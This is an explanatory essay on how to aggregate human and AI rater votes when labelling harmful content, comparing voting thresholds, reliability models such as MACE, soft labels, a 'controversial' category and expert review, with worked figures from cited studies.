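The case for acting on one flag is weaker when raters all miss the same prompts. Suppose no rater recognises 20 percent of the harmful prompts, perhaps because they use unfamiliar slang, and each rater catches 75 percent of the rest. The average catch rate is still 60 percent, but five raters under the any-rater rule now miss 10 harmful prompts instead of 0.5. Requiring one flag instead of two catches only 0.6 more harmful prompts. Assuming false flags stay independent, that change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 330 times as bad as a false label.

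Shared false flags have the opposite effect. Suppose the misses are independent again, but all the false flags fall on a tenth of the harmless prompts, and half of the raters would flag each of those prompts. The any-rater rule then produces 92 false labels instead of 215. Of those 92 prompts, 77 get at least two flags, so going from two flags to one adds only 15 false labels. The one-flag rule is better once a miss is more than about 4 times as bad as a false label. Choosing between one flag and two therefore requires knowing whether raters make mistakes on the same items, as well as their average error rates.

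Li and Hai tested how much this matters for AI judges. They had 28 language models judge items with known answers, such as whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose thresholds for five cost ratios, and measured the resulting losses on the other half:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (scaled) |
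|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60.25 |
| From costs and error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from taking into account error rates and the seriousness of each kind of error, and the rest came from modelling correlations. These tests treated one kind of error as at most four times as serious as the other, so they give little guidance about harms where a miss is a hundred times as serious as a false alarm.

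Adding judges also helps less when their answers are correlated. When the researchers asked one model the same question several times, the estimated correlation between its answers was usually close to 1, and taking a majority of three hardly reduced the loss. Models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6 on the same scale. Li and Hai calculate that, for most of the correlations they measured, a majority vote among an unlimited number of judges who are each right 80 percent of the time would still make 21 to 90 percent as many errors as a single judge.

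### Testing every threshold on one set of votes

An experiment outside harm labelling shows the whole trade-off. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, had 15 crowd workers highlight the names of diseases in each of several hundred medical abstracts. They compared the results with experts' annotations, using every possible threshold from one vote to fifteen. Recall is the share of the experts' annotations that the crowd found:

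| Votes required, out of 15 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

For every 100 disease mentions that the experts marked, requiring one vote found 98 and added about 127 false ones. Requiring six votes found 88 and added about 14. The one-vote rule therefore added about 12 false mentions for each extra correct one. Some of the false mentions were near misses, because "breast cancer" counted as wrong if the experts had marked "early onset breast cancer".

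A threshold of six votes, 40 percent of the panel and so less than a majority, gave the highest F1 score. Good and colleagues then drew smaller panels from the same votes and chose the best threshold for each panel size. The F1 score rose from 78 with one worker to 87 with eight, then levelled off. Larger panels didn't lower the score, because the threshold could rise with panel size.

Finding the best threshold required expert annotations. A harm-labelling project can find its own by having experts label a random sample of its items, including some that nobody flagged. If the experts check only flagged items, the project can measure its precision but not how many harmful items it misses.

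### Does a reliability model support trusting one flag?

A project without expert labels can try to estimate its raters' error rates from their votes alone. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a separate catch rate and false-flag rate. A common way to fit it starts from the majority labels and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Li and colleagues note that this procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

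MACE is a related model with a simpler account of mistakes. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a rater either gives the true answer or is "spamming", which means answering without regard to the item. The model estimates how often each rater spams and which answers they prefer when they do. Compared with majority voting, it raised accuracy from 90 to 93 percent on one language task with known answers and from 93 to 94 percent on another. Both methods scored 99 percent on a third.

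Ziegenbein and colleagues found that the labels from MACE, a reliability method, were closest to those of the any-rater rule. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical labels and about 0 for chance agreement. For overall inappropriateness, MACE had an alpha of 0.95 with the any-rater labels, 0.54 with the majority labels and 0.16 with labels that required all three votes. For 11 of the 14 categories, its alpha with the any-rater labels was 1.00.

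This suggests that lone flags can come from reliable people, so critics of the rule have a reason to check them before dismissing them. But MACE had no correct labels to learn from, and its assumptions can also produce this result. Suppose each rater gives the true answer half of the time and otherwise answers from habit, saying "no" 98 percent of the time. A "yes" is then much stronger evidence than a "no", because it rarely comes from habit. With one "yes" and two "no" votes, the probability that the true answer is "yes" is 93 percent.

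That figure also relies on MACE's assumption that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If only 5 percent of items were truly inappropriate, the same votes would give a figure of 40 percent. Another reason for caution is Ziegenbein and colleagues' least-used category, which covered problems that fitted nowhere else. The raters agreed on it no better than chance, yet MACE's labels matched the any-rater labels with an alpha of 1.00.

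MACE's labels don't always match those of lone raters so completely. In *What is the ground truth?*, five students listened to each of 3,930 sound clips and ticked the sounds they heard. Across ten kinds of sound, the any-rater rule produced 11,994 labels, majority rule 5,392 and MACE 9,351. For the four rarest sounds, MACE's count was closer to the majority-rule count. There were no correct labels to compare with, so the counts don't show which method was right. A listener can easily miss a faint footstep, so one listener's tick may deserve more trust than one rater's objection to a joke.

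Even with good estimates of each rater's error rates, a model can mislabel difficult items. In the basic Dawid–Skene model, a rater is equally likely to catch every harmful item, whether it is an open threat or a coded one. Singer and colleagues add a difficulty for each item and let it differ between rare and common classes. Their model had the highest recall for the rare class across 33 datasets and remained competitive on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. Balanced accuracy matters here because a rule can achieve high recall by labelling more items harmful.

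All these models treat at least some disagreement as error, which is a problem when raters hold different values. Fleisig and colleagues used MACE and two other methods to rank raters by reliability, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On the DICES safety ratings, MACE beat the baseline of removing nobody at identifying careless raters, but only when it removed fewer than 10 percent of the raters. On a survey of crowd workers' opinions, none of the methods beat that baseline. As each method removed more people, the average rating eventually moved further from the careful raters' average.

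### Keeping the share of flags

A project can train a classifier to predict the share of raters who flagged each item, which avoids choosing a voting rule before training. The average share equals the flag propensity for any panel size, so adding raters makes the target more precise without pushing it up. A well-trained classifier estimates what share of people would object to an item, and the developer can choose the cutoff later.

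The target for a single prompt is imprecise when the panel is small. If 20 percent of people would flag a prompt, 33 percent of panels of five give it a target of 0, and 26 percent give it 0.4 or more. Training can average out these errors if the data contain many similar prompts, but not for a rare kind of harm with only a few examples. The share of raters who flag a prompt also doesn't show who objected. A target of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of every group objects, or that everyone in one small group does.

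Some researchers therefore model groups of raters separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree and compares several ways of learning from the groups. One of these, the multitask approach, trains one model on several sets of labels at once. It consistently did better than the majority-vote baseline on hate speech, and it was the best approach in 18 of 40 language datasets across all the tasks, which included sentiment and emotion. It still did poorly where examples were scarce, such as in a Yoruba dataset where only 5 percent of the texts were hateful. Grouping also requires each person to label enough items to show whom they agree with, and many crowd workers label only a few.

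### A third label for disputed items

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. Developers must decide whether to treat this content as safe or unsafe, a choice they wouldn't see with a yes/no label. On seven English tests of prompt classification, the largest model's average F1 score is 86 whether controversial prompts always count as unsafe or always count as safe. Qwen reports an average of 90, which uses the better option for each test. A developer can match that only by knowing which option suits the application.

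Qwen built its third label, "controversial", from disagreements between classifiers. A project with several human raters could build it from split votes, but if any disagreement makes an item controversial, adding raters increases the share of items labelled controversial instead of the share labelled harmful. An item that 10 percent of people would flag gets a split vote 27 percent of the time with three raters and 65 percent with ten. Using the label only when the share of raters who flag an item falls within a range, such as 20 to 60 percent, avoids this steady growth.

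### Sending flagged items to an expert

A project can send every flagged item to an expert, which keeps the sensitivity of the any-rater rule without all its false labels. In the opening example, the expert would review 264 of the 1,000 prompts. If the expert caught 95 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones, the result would be 3 misses and 4 false labels, compared with 4.4 misses and 21 false labels under the two-flag rule without review.

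However, the expert's workload grows with the panel. Ten raters would send the expert 431 prompts, and twenty would send 659, although only 50 are harmful. The project should therefore either keep the first panel small or require more flags as the panel grows.

Experts who settle disagreements among annotators often side with the majority, but not always. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined a dataset of 20,000 posts that three annotators labelled for sexism, with experts settling disagreements. On the basic question of whether a post was sexist, the majority label matched the final label on 96.6 percent of posts, and the label that the fewest annotators chose matched it on 85.1 percent. If the experts changed no unanimous labels, these figures imply that the annotators split on about 18 percent of posts, and that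 the experts sided with the outvoted annotator on about 18 percent of those.

Neither the majority nor the lone annotator was always right by the experts' standard, which supports reviewing disputed posts. But a review triggered only by flags can't catch a harmful post that no one flagged. A random check of unflagged posts would show how common these are.

### What if no correct answer exists?

When raters disagree because they hold different values, they don't have catch rates or false-flag rates, so the earlier formula for the best threshold doesn't apply. The share of raters who flag an item still estimates what share of the rater pool objects to it.

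A proportional quorum can turn that share into a policy. Suppose that leaving a post online costs each person who objects to it four times as much as removing it costs each person who doesn't. If a share p of users object, removal does less harm overall when 4p > 1 − p, or when p is above 20 percent. The project can then label a post harmful if more than 20 percent of raters flag it:

| Share of people who object | Harmful label with 5 raters | Harmful label with 50 raters |
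|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 47% | 92% |

Larger panels apply this policy more accurately. The any-rater rule can't implement it, because each added rater lowers the share of objectors needed to make a harmful label likely.

The right quorum depends on the use. Pandya and colleagues contrast a live stream that tolerates no sexism with a large social network that might act only when most users would object. The rater pool also has to resemble the people affected. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* argues that a majority shouldn't override minority labels from a diverse pool. A 20 percent quorum only partly prevents this, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the pool can't reach it alone. Such a group would need a separate quorum for its own members' votes.

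Reliability models suit this situation least, because they can mistake an unusual opinion for carelessness. But not every disagreement reflects a sincere opinion. Pandya and colleagues had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from a second sexism dataset, and the expert found that 69 percent of the disagreements reflected defensible views. One post compared women to delicate flowers, which some readers might take as a compliment and others as a stereotype.

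Expert review can still remove votes based on a misreading or a slip. But for the flower post, an expert can only add another opinion, and Pandya and colleagues warn that labels settled by an expert carry that expert's biases. A "controversial" label, or the share of raters who objected, describes such a post more accurately than a verdict.
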